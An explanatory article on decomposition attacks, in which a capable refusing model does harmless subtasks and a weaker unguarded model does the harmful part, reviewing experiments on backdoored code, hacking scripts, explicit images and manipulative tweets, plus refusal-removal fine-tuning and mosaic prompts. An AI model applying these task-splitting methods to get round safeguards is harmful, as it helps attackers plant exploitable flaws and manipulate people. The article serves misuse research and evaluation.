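# Misuse of a refusing frontier model and an unguarded open model in combination

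## Strong models that refuse and weak models that comply

Misuse of AI models in combination means using two or more models together for a harmful purpose that none of them would fulfill alone. The case researchers have studied most involves a highly capable model trained to refuse harmful requests and a less capable model that complies with them. A person with a harmful goal divides the work, gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the capable model and the objectionable parts to the other, and combines the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. The idea began as a theoretical argument in 2023, and since 2024 experimenters have tried to measure how much the capable model adds to what a person could do without it.

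Most of these models are large language models, programs that answer requests in text or computer code. A model's answers depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can change how the model behaves.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges releases on a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders cannot reach at all to models published with their training data and code and no limits on use. It classes Claude 4 and GPT-5 as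 closed and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight. The popular label "open source" fits few open-weight models, because their developers seldom publish the training code or data.

Developers protect a closed model with three kinds of safeguards. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights until it declines harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Account monitoring lets the developer check who is asking, watch for patterns of abuse and cut people off. A developer can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

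Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of these safeguards. Filters are separate from the model, so people who run it on their own hardware can leave them out. The developer can no longer monitor use because requests don't pass through its servers. It also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

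Refusals are trained into a model's weights and travel with them, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In their judgement, enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat the safeguards of any model, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the work onerous. Even harmless fine-tuning, done to adapt a model to an ordinary job, can weaken refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one person needs to remove the refusals, because the altered copy can then circulate among many users who could not have made it themselves. They add that the largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so the danger from those models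 comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

A model that refuses may have the relevant knowledge but not provide it, whereas a weak model without refusals will try anything and often get it wrong. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. Developers test helpful-only models, which are versions without refusals, to learn what a model can do when it does not refuse. The difference between capability and refusal also appears in attempts to make open-weight models safer. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues find more mixed results. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but poorly for simple tendencies such as refusal, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect.

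### Why each release looks safe

Considered one at a time, neither kind of model seems to give a malicious person very much. The most capable models can do dangerous work, but they refuse it and sit behind their developers' safeguards. The models that will comply, either as released or after someone has removed their refusals, are not capable enough to do dangerous work well. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues against this reasoning, though it grants that in principle the reasoning leads only to safe releases.

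OpenAI reasoned in a similar way when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company knew that others could remove the model's refusals, so it did not rely on them. Instead, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level called High in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also checked whether the release would advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general. It concluded in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that this was unlikely, because other open models already scored at or near the same marks on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish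 the weights.

That is a serious worst-case test, stricter than testing the model's refusals. It measures how capable a malicious person could make gpt-oss by fine-tuning it, and whether other open models were already as good. It doesn't cover a person who uses gpt-oss alongside a stronger closed model. Reasoning about safe releases assumes, usually without saying so, that a single model must do the whole harmful task. But a person who splits the task between models can combine the capability of one with the compliance of another.

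"Weak" here means weaker than the best models available at the same time. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. An open-weight model that counts as weak in August 2026 is thus about as good at hacking as the best closed models were between January and April.

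### From permitted pieces to a second model

The idea that harmless pieces can make a harmful whole is older than language models. Isaac Asimov used it in his fiction as a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to hurt a human being. Several robots each perform an act that looks innocent to them, and together the acts poison a man. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea into the study of language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023), where they credit Asimov in a footnote.

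They describe a filter as a function f that compares a text x with a set P of permitted texts. If x is in P, the filter returns it unchanged, so f(x) = x. Otherwise, it returns a permitted text, such as an apology. They give three reasons why such a filter cannot guarantee safety.

One reason is Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation proved in 1953, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Whether a program does something forbidden is a question of this type. The theorem holds strictly only for idealised machines with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but they note that the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests the difficulty is real in practice too. A related result is that if a model can deliver forbidden content in a form that only the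 recipient can read, a filter cannot determine from the text alone whether to let it through.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text as a set of pieces and a structure that puts them together. A user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation. The filter finds each piece permissible and never sees the other pieces or the structure, so it passes all the materials for the forbidden text without an error in any single decision. They call such requests mosaic prompts. They conclude that filtering belongs to computer security and should borrow that field's methods, including access control and user monitoring. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Position* (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

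Taken to the extreme, the argument proves too much, because every text breaks down into letters and no usable filter could forbid letters. Glukhov and colleagues respond that a person who knows in what order to put the letters already has the text and has learned nothing from the model. The user has to know S, and also which harmless requests will produce the right pieces. The danger therefore lies with pieces large enough to contain something the user lacked and small enough to look innocent. Whether a harmful task breaks into such pieces depends on the task, and Glukhov and colleagues say that this has to be determined case by case. They showed that a filter cannot guarantee safety, but experiments were needed to find out how often an attacker would succeed.

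Their attacker also had only one model to ask, so when a task contained a part that no rewording could make harmless, the attacker had to do that part by hand. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt removed this obstacle in June 2024 by adding a second model. The strong model does the hard, harmless parts of the task, and a weak model does the easy, harmful ones. They also showed that the weak model could divide up the task, and the pairs they tested mostly succeeded more often than either model alone. The version that the same conference published a year later (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) kept the conclusion that testing models individually is inadequate.

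Newspapers, and sometimes researchers, use "jailbreak" for three things that should be kept apart. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model with safeguards produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. Each request q has a set T of forbidden answers, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in T and 0 otherwise. A model is secure in this sense if no request scores 1.

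Decomposition against a single model leaves that score at zero. The attacker never obtains an answer from T, and instead tries to learn something from many permitted answers taken together. Glukhov and colleagues call this attacker an inferential adversary, and they measure success by how much closer the answers bring the attacker to knowing the forbidden information. A model can therefore be perfectly secure by the previous paragraph's definition and still leak a great deal.

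In decomposition across two models, the strong model's answers also stay outside T, but a weak model does the work the strong one would refuse, which widens the range of tasks the attacker can carry out. The distinction between this and decomposition against one model is not sharp. In the 2024 experiments of Glukhov and colleagues, a small model wrote the harmless questions for a larger one and combined its replies, so two models were already at work, although the researchers were studying how much information the larger one gave away.

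Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Perfect refusal training would end jailbreaks, but it would not prevent decomposition, in which the strong model answers only questions it is supposed to answer. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that even a perfectly aligned frontier model, one that never produces a harmful output, can still enable harm. They acknowledge that they did not try very hard to jailbreak the strong models in their study, and that better jailbreaks might have beaten the combinations of models on some tasks. Their claim is about a future in which jailbreaks are very difficult or impossible but decomposition still works.

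### The threat model in symbols

In computer security, a threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker can do, and what counts as success. The one in Jones and colleagues is short enough to give in full.

The attacker has a set of models, M. Each model m in the set turns a prompt x into an output o, written o = m(x). There is a test r that settles whether an output is what the attacker was after: r(o) = 1 if it is, and r(o) = 0 if it is not. The attack goes in rounds. In round n the attacker has the transcript τ of everything so far, which lists the model, the prompt and the output of each earlier round:

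τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

The attacker is a function a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ) that chooses the next prompt xₙ and the next model mₙ. The chosen model returns oₙ. If r(oₙ) = 1, the attacker has succeeded. Otherwise there is another round, and the attempt fails after N rounds without success.

The definition contains no term for safety or refusal. A refusal is treated like any other output for which r(o) = 0, and the attacker may respond by turning to another model. Ordinary misuse of a single model is the special case in which M contains only one model or several copies of it. The attacker gains from a larger set only when the models in it are good at different things. Jones and colleagues study differences in refusal and skill, but they note that models might also differ in the tools or information they can access.

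The test r evaluates one output at a time, so the last model called must produce the finished output. A strong model would refuse to do that, so in practice the last call goes to the weak one. The test also has only two values, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a useless answer, or a minor harm from a grave one.

N stands in for everything that makes an attacker give up, such as money and patience. The definition includes no defender, such as a provider that notices a suspicious run of requests and closes the account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later added a defender who watches the attacker's stream of queries. The attacker has both helpful-only and safety-trained models and tries to get as much misuse as possible without refusal or detection. Weak models find the paper's test questions too hard and strong models consistently refuse them,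 so these are the questions for which a second model could matter.

### Why the attacker must have limits

Jones and colleagues point out a flaw in this definition. An expert attacker who could produce the harmful output unaided can type it out, ask any model to copy it, and collect an output with r(o) = 1. As written, the definition counts this as misuse, so the weakest and the most cautious models would both fail the test, and combining two models would give the attacker no advantage over using one. Asking whether a set of models "can be misused" is therefore uninformative until one specifies what the attacker cannot do alone.

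They name two situations in which the attacker does have limits. The first is automation. If the misuse has to run at scale, the attacker must choose one strategy in advance and apply it to many tasks without stepping in to fix each one. A skilled programmer might be able to write any one of a thousand harmful scripts but not have time to write them all. The second is work beyond human skill, which nobody could do unaided, however much time they had.

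Jones and colleagues mainly study automation, though they say that some of their tasks would be hard for most people. A high success rate for a pair of models therefore shows that this kind of misuse can run cheaply and without supervision, but not that a patient expert would gain anything. Many readers will have in mind a novice who wants to do something far above their own ability. The definition can include novices, but finding out what they gain requires trials with people.

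### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the worry. Suppose a harmful task has two parts, one hard and harmless, the other easy and harmful, and succeeds only if both parts do. The strong model succeeds at the hard part 90% of the time and always refuses the easy part. The weak model succeeds at the hard part 5% of the time and at the easy part 60% of the time.

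| Who does the work | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90% | 0% (refuses) | 0% |
| Weak model alone | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Strong model on the hard part, weak model on the easy part | 90% | 60% | 54% |

The last column is the misuse rate, the share of harmful tasks completed correctly under a given method, calculated by multiplying the previous two columns. Testing each model alone would correctly give a rate of 0% for the strong model and 3% for the weak one. The strong model's help raises the weak model's rate by 51 percentage points, an increase known as misuse uplift.

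The pattern does not depend on these particular figures. A single model has to do every part itself, so the best result from any one model is the largest of the products. A combination can use the best model for each part, so its result is the product of the largest values, which is never smaller than the best single model's result.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. Some tasks are probably harder in every part, but this matters little here. However the parts are related, the pair succeeds at both between 50% and 60% of the time, and the weak model alone does so at most 5% of the time.

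The more dangerous assumption behind the 54% figure is that the weak model can always combine its own part with the strong model's work. A model of modest ability may well not understand what it has received. If it fails to combine the parts half the time, the rate drops to 27%. The pair would do worse than the weak model alone only if this step failed more than about 94% of the time.

The example also assumes that the hard part of the task is harmless and the harmful part is easy. If the hard part were itself harmful, the strong model would refuse it, the weak model would succeed at it 5% of the time, and no help with the rest of the task could raise the overall success rate above 5%. Much of the disagreement about how serious decomposition attacks are is about how many dangerous tasks have a hard part that is also harmful.

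If the attacker could make three independent attempts and test whether each one succeeded, the pair's success rate would rise from 54% to about 90% and the weak model's from 3% to about 9%, while the strong model's would stay at zero. This is why the limit N matters, although real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so retrying would help less than these figures suggest. If the weak model instead improves until it can do the hard part half the time, it succeeds 30% of the time alone. The uplift from the strong model then falls from 51 points to 24, although the pair still succeeds 54% of the time.

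## The first experiments on splitting a harmful task between two models

Jones and colleagues tested their argument in four experiments, on computer code with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. The strong language models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of capability. The weak ones were five open-weight models from 2023. Three were Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the other two were Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI.

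The team queried the closed models in April and May 2024. The July 2025 conference version has the same numbers and no newer models, so all the results describe model pairs that are now more than two years old.

### Division by hand

Some harmful tasks consist of a large harmless piece of work and a small harmful change to it. A person can see this split immediately, turn it into a fixed procedure and apply it to hundreds of tasks. The strong model does the harmless work, and the weak model makes the harmful change.

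The attacker in the code experiment wants a program that does a useful job but contains a security flaw, perhaps to contribute it to a public software project and exploit the flaw after other people have installed it. Jones and colleagues cite a backdoor discovered in 2024 in a widely used Linux utility. In the experiment, the strong model writes the program, without any mention of a flaw, and the weak model adds the flaw.

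The test set has 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced university class. Each needs a single script and concerns a subject where security matters, such as letting users upload files to a server. Each question comes with three possible flaws, for a total of 300 examples. Claude 3 Opus wrote both the questions and the flaws, because its questions were much harder than those from the other models the team tried.

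GPT-4, an OpenAI model that took no other part in the experiment, judged whether each program would do its job without changes and whether it contained the flaw in an exploitable form. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4 answered yes to both questions. The grade therefore depends on GPT-4's reading of the code, not on running it.

The table gives the success rates in percent for each weak model by itself and with each strong model.

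| Weak model | Alone, asked directly | Alone, doing both steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Llama 2 70B succeeded on 6 of the 300 examples when asked directly and on 128 with help from Opus, a misuse uplift of 40.7 percentage points. Opus scored 0.0% on the same examples by itself.

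Jones and colleagues also checked why the single models failed. They counted an answer as a refusal if it did not begin like a Python script. This test is rough, because it would also count a model that put a friendly remark before its code. By this measure, Opus and Sonnet refused every time, even when asked only to alter an existing program. Mistral 7B and Mixtral almost never refused, so their failures came from lack of skill.

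The two smaller Llama models are open-weight, but the team used them as Meta released them, with their refusal training intact, so they were neither frontier models nor unguarded ones. Llama 2 13B refused 97% of direct requests and 84% of requests that gave it a finished program to alter. Llama 2 7B refused about half the time in both situations. These refusals explain why the 13B model scored lower. Among answers that contained code, success rates with a strong model's help were similar, at about 18% for the 7B model and 16% for the 13B. An attacker could use copies with the refusals already removed, which would probably have done better.

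The same procedure worked for images. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open-weight Stable Diffusion together succeeded 30% of the time at making explicit images of adults in unrealistic settings, while neither succeeded more than 2% of the time alone.

### Separating the effect of combining from the effect of dividing

Using a pair of models differs from asking one model directly in that the task is divided into steps and two models share the work. Dividing the task can help by itself, because each step is simpler than the whole or because a model that refuses the whole request will accept the parts. If division alone explained the pair's advantage, the strong model would be unnecessary, and testing models one at a time would miss nothing as long as the testers also tried dividing the task.

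Jones and colleagues ran a control in which one model did every subtask. Because the control followed the same steps as the pair of models, any difference in results must come from having the strong model do the harmless part.

When Llama 2 70B wrote the program and then added the flaw, it succeeded 3.3% of the time, 1.3 percentage points more than with a direct request. When Opus had both jobs, it succeeded 0.0% of the time because it refused to add the flaw. When Opus wrote the program and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 42.7%, which is 39.4 points higher than when Llama did both.

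The control also suggests that the pair did more than get round the weak model's own refusals. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of direct requests. In the control it refused only 3% of the time, but it still almost always failed because its code was not good enough.

Splitting the task lowered the success rates of the two Mistral AI models, from 24.3% to 17.0% for Mistral 7B and from 25.3% to 16.3% for Mixtral. Jones and colleagues do not discuss the drop. One plausible reason is that two steps give a model of modest skill two chances to go wrong, whereas a direct request asks for a single program that already contains the flaw.

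Because of the drop, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Mixtral with Opus beat the control by 15.0 points but beat Mixtral asked directly by only 6.0. Comparison with the control shows what caused a gain, but an attacker without the strong model can use whichever method works best, which for Mixtral was the direct request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the later benchmark with a defender who watches the queries, also subtracts the rate the weak model reaches when prompted directly.

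### Unequal gains across weak models

On their own, Mistral 7B and Mixtral succeeded at almost the same rate, 24.3% and 25.3%, and neither refused. With Opus, Mistral 7B's rate doubled to 49.7%, while Mixtral's rose to 31.3%. With Haiku, Mixtral's rate was 24.3%, slightly lower than on its own. So a weak model's success rate on its own did not predict how much it would gain from a strong one.

Opus received the same programming questions whichever weak model was to alter its answer, so the difference must come from the altering. Mistral 7B was better at taking a program written by another model and adding the flaw without breaking it. A simple calculation that multiplies the success rates of the parts leaves out this step, which here determined whether the strong model's help added 25 points or 6.

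Size did not predict the gain either. Mistral 7B has a tenth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B but did better in combination with all three strong models. Jones and colleagues read the table as evidence that misuse grows with the quality of both models, and they expect the problem to worsen as models improve. As they point out, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral did much better than the two small Llama models. But refusals account for much of that gap, and the order among those three does not follow capability.

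The choice of strong model mattered less than the choice of weak model. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models, usually by a few points. Llama 2 70B gained 37.0 points when paired with Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model, and only 3.7 more with Opus. Haiku could apparently handle programs at the level of an advanced class, so a stronger model had little to improve. The gap between Haiku and Opus might have been wider on harder programs.

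### Division by machine

Many tasks have no obvious split. A hacking script, for example, may be harmful as a whole, with no harmless version for the strong model to write first. For these tasks, Jones and colleagues had the weak model do the dividing. It proposes three related but harmless tasks, which the strong model solves. The weak model then attempts the original task, using the three solutions as worked examples. The strong model never receives the harmful task, and no person has to divide each task by hand.

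The test set consisted of 130 hacking tasks, each achievable with a single script. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 again judged whether each script would do what its task required. The team left out the Llama 2 models because the strong models' solutions were too long for them to take as input. The team also tried the Claude models in the weak model's role, and Haiku complied often enough to give measurable results. Success rates are again in percent.

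| Model that attempts the harmful task | Alone, asked directly | Alone, doing every step | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 |

Mixtral solved 14 of the 130 tasks alone and 28 with worked examples from Opus. When it had to work out the practice tasks itself, it solved only 11 of the 130, so practice by itself did not help. Mixtral refused fewer than 1% of requests under every method, so the examples improved its skill and did not just make it refuse less.

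Most of Haiku's gain, by contrast, came from dividing the task rather than from using a second model. It did nearly as well with its own worked examples as with Opus's, and its refusals fell from 85% of direct requests to 55%.

Mistral 7B gained the least in the script experiment, rising from 3 tasks to 8 at best, although it had gained far more than Mixtral in the code experiment. A possible explanation is that the weak model altered a finished program in the code experiment, but had to write the harmful program itself in the script experiment, with only related programs as examples. A model that is too weak may not be able to turn good examples into a good answer, though two models are too few to establish this.

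These rates are much lower than those in the code experiment. Even the best pair failed on almost four tasks in five. Automated division can be used on tasks that have no natural split, but the strong model helps only indirectly. It solves problems that resemble the harmful one but writes no part of the final script.

### Why harmless worked examples can help

Language models can learn a method from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. This could help a weak model with a harmful task because much of what makes such a task difficult is not itself harmful. A hacking script has to be a working program, and most of the ways a weak model's program fails are ordinary programming mistakes. A correct solution to a similar harmless problem shows the model how to avoid them, and adapting that solution is easier than inventing one.

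The weak model could also write its own examples, as it did in the control, but they would contain the same mistakes. Research on harmless tasks shows the effect more directly. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4, invent and solve practice problems before answering a question from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They checked 50 practice problems related to the question and 50 randomly chosen mathematics problems by hand. GPT-3.5 had solved 62% of the related problems correctly, against 86% of the random ones, because the related problems tended to be harder.

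Qin and colleagues then kept the related problems but replaced GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's, which raised the score on the MATH questions from 37.0% to 44.4%. With random numbers in place of the answers, the score was 36.0%. They concluded that the accuracy of the examples was the main factor. As in division by machine, the weaker model chooses the related problems and the stronger one supplies correct solutions, but here the task is a mathematics question instead of a harmful one.

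*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), an earlier paper on the same technique, found that smaller models did better with worked examples supplied by the researchers than with examples they wrote themselves, while the reverse was true of larger models. A weak model that becomes good enough to write its own examples may therefore need the strong model less.

Qin and colleagues also found that on mathematics, when GPT-3.5 wrote and solved its own examples, unrelated ones, even questions about biology, helped as much as related ones or more. Part of the benefit may therefore have nothing to do with shared content. Jones and colleagues did not try giving the weak model a strong model's solutions to unrelated tasks, so their results do not show how closely the harmless tasks must resemble the harmful one.

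### Simulated persuasion

The last experiment tested automated task splitting on political manipulation. The attacker had to write three tweets that would make a particular Twitter user think less of a particular American politician. In a harder version, the tweets had to work on two users at once. Mistral 7B was the weak model and Opus the strong one. The team tested only this pair because each request included long tweet histories, and under Anthropic's usage limits, testing a single strong model took days.

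The user histories came from 100 fake accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation. No real person read the new tweets. GPT-4 read an account's past tweets and predicted whether the user would engage with the new tweet and feel worse about the politician afterwards.

| Target | Mistral 7B, asked directly | Mistral 7B, doing every step | Mistral 7B with Opus | Opus alone |
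|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Two users | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Jones and colleagues report that the benefit of combining models, measured as a relative increase over the control, grew from 5% for one user to 33% for two. In percentage points, the gains are 3.7 and 8.4.

In the control, dividing the task without a strong model raised Mistral 7B's rate by 20.7 points for a single user, and adding Opus raised it by only 3.7 more. For two users, dividing the task added 7.6 points and Opus added another 8.4. These results fit the team's suggestion that a second model matters more on harder tasks, but they cover only two levels of difficulty and one pair of models.

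### How much could be chance

Jones and colleagues print an error margin with every rate, such as 42.7 ± 2.9 for Llama 2 70B with Opus. The margin is one standard error, which measures how far a rate would typically move if the team had drawn a different set of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests in which every task either succeeds or fails. With success rate p on n independent tasks,

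SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A rate of 42.7% measured on 300 tasks has a standard error of √(0.427 × 0.573 / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 37% to 48%. For any rate p measured on 300 tasks, the standard error is at most about 2.9 points, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

The formula gives an error of zero for a rate of 0%, which is too low, because a model that fails on all 300 examples could still have a true success rate of up to about 1%. This does not affect the main comparisons.

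Miller compares two methods by combining their standard errors, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A gap of less than about two combined standard errors could easily be due to chance. This calculation gives the following results for the published rates.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: Llama 2 70B with Opus, against alone | 40.7 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
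| Code: Mistral 7B with Opus, against alone | 25.4 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Code: Mixtral with Opus, against alone | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Scripts: Mixtral with Opus, against alone | 10.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Tweets, one user: pair against control | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Tweets, two users: pair against control | 8.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the first two gaps. Mixtral's gain on code and the strong model's contribution with one Twitter user could both be due to chance. The other two gaps are probably real but not firmly established.

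These errors may also be too small, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. In the code experiment, each group of three examples shares one programming question and probably much the same program from the strong model. If that program is bad, all three are likely to fail. Miller shows that on some tests the error is more than three times as large after accounting for such groups. In the worst case, the three examples in each group always succeed or fail together, so the 300 examples give only as much information as 100. The standard error for Llama 2 70B with Opus would then be 4.9 points instead of 2.9, and the gap would still be about eight times its error. The tweets also came in groups of three, and with the same correction the gap for two users would be small enough to be due to chance.

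All the methods were tested on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would usually give a smaller error than comparing totals, but the published tables contain only totals.

### A language model as the judge

The standard error accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for mistakes in the grading. GPT-4 did all the grading in three of the four experiments. Jones and colleagues chose it mainly because of cost. The code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, and they note that even some of the paper's authors struggled to judge the programs without a language model's help.

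Their main defence is that the judge's mistakes should affect single models and pairs alike. Suppose the judge passes a share s of the programs that really succeed and a share f of those that really fail. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

m = sp + f(1 − p)

For two methods with true rates p₁ and p₂, the measured gap is then (s − f)(p₁ − p₂). Since s − f is at most 1, a judge that makes the same mistakes on both methods makes the gap look smaller than it is, but cannot create a gap where none exists.

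The defence fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one method's programs than on the other's, and studies of model judges suggest that it might. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 2,686 functions and checked their verdicts by running tests. GPT-4-turbo, the type of GPT-4 that Jones and colleagues used, was the best judge but still passed half of the incorrect functions. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) shows that superficial changes to a program can lead a model to approve code it had correctly rejected, and that larger models were not reliably more resistant. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), small changes to the prompt still altered the verdicts of newer GPT-based judges.

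A program that Opus wrote and a weak model altered probably looks more professional than one the weak model wrote alone. If GPT-4 is more easily misled by professional-looking code, it will overrate the programs that the two models produced together. Jones and colleagues reply that the weak model writes the final version in both cases, so GPT-4 should not favour either. This only partly answers the concern, because an altered program may retain much of Opus's code.

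The published rates give some idea of how often GPT-4 could have wrongly passed programs. In the control, Llama 2 70B produced code almost every time and GPT-4 passed only 3.3% of its attempts, so GPT-4 was far stricter on these programs than the judge in the experiments of Crupi and colleagues. For programs that began with Opus, the results for Llama 2 7B give a rough upper limit. About 18% of the programs it altered passed, so if GPT-4 was equally lenient with every weak model's alterations, it wrongly passed at most 18% of the failures. Even at that limit, the measured rate of 42.7% for Llama 2 70B implies a true rate of about 30%. But GPT-4 may not have been equally lenient, since Llama 2 7B may have damaged the programs in more obvious ways.

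Human grading supports the pattern in one experiment. The team labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one, and the pair beat the control by 10 to 42 points across all three kinds of scene. So combining models can have a large effect even when humans do the grading, although image editing is a different skill from programming.

Jones and colleagues also cite the size of the gaps as a reason to trust the code result. Grading errors would have to be enormous, and concentrated in the model pairs, to produce a rise from 3% to 43% where there was no real difference. This is a good argument for Llama 2 70B and a fairly good one for Mistral 7B. It doesn't support the smaller gains, such as Mixtral's 6 points on code or the 3.7 points for a single Twitter user, because a slight grading preference for polished work could produce the whole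 effect.

### Invented tasks and a missing comparison

Language models also wrote the tasks, because Jones and colleagues found no existing test sets for the kinds of misuse they wanted to study. They concede that the questions Claude 3 Opus wrote vary somewhat less than human-written ones would. They argue that the variety was sufficient because most success rates lie strictly between 0% and 100%, whereas near-identical questions would push each rate towards one end or the other.

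The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Every task in the code experiment is an ordinary program plus a flaw, so a harmless version always exists and the hard part is always harmless. The experiment shows that the attack works on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't estimate how many of the tasks real attackers care about are similar. A real attacker would also need the flaw to escape notice in code review, but GPT-4 graded only whether it was present and exploitable.

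Each method also had only one attempt at each task, and retrying would raise the success rates of the weak models alone as well as those of the pairs. Jones and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what combinations can do, since they tried only simple ways of combining models. But they put similarly little effort into the single models, so the results are not a lower bound on the uplift from combining models.

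The same is true of the strong models, whose scores come from prompts with only mild jailbreak attempts. In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues call this largely irrelevant, because an attacker of fixed skill still gains from the combination. That reasoning supports the claim that combining models can help an attacker, but without a strong jailbreak for comparison, the experiments do not show how much the combination improved on the best method already available.

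## Measuring how much the refusing model contributes

To measure what a refusing model adds, researchers need tasks that the weak model cannot do alone and that the strong model refuses when asked directly. Few safety tests contain such tasks, because their designers wanted to know whether a model refuses.

### Why ordinary safety tests miss the effect

Some tests are too easy to measure how much the refusing model contributes. HarmBench is a widely used collection of harmful requests. Davis Brown, Mahdi Sabbaghi and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, completes more than 90% of HarmBench tasks with minimal prompting. Even a much stronger model could therefore add at most 10 percentage points.

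WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has the opposite fault. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security deliberately cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not itself dangerous, so strong models are unlikely to refuse them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions, so an attacker could simply ask those models directly.

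Brown and colleagues make the same complaint about the 2024 experiments of Jones and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both newer than the Claude 3 models used in those experiments, did not refuse the study's example tasks. Whether a task requires a second model therefore depends partly on which strong model the attacker asks.

### Misuse uplift

Let M(W) be the misuse rate of the weak model W alone, and M(W, S) its misuse rate when it can also put questions to the strong model S. The misuse uplift is

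uplift = M(W, S) − M(W)

The formula does not include the strong model's own misuse rate, so a model that refuses every harmful request can still have a large uplift. A model that complies with every request can have a small uplift if the weak model was already good enough. Uplift cannot exceed 1 − M(W), so its maximum falls as weak models improve.

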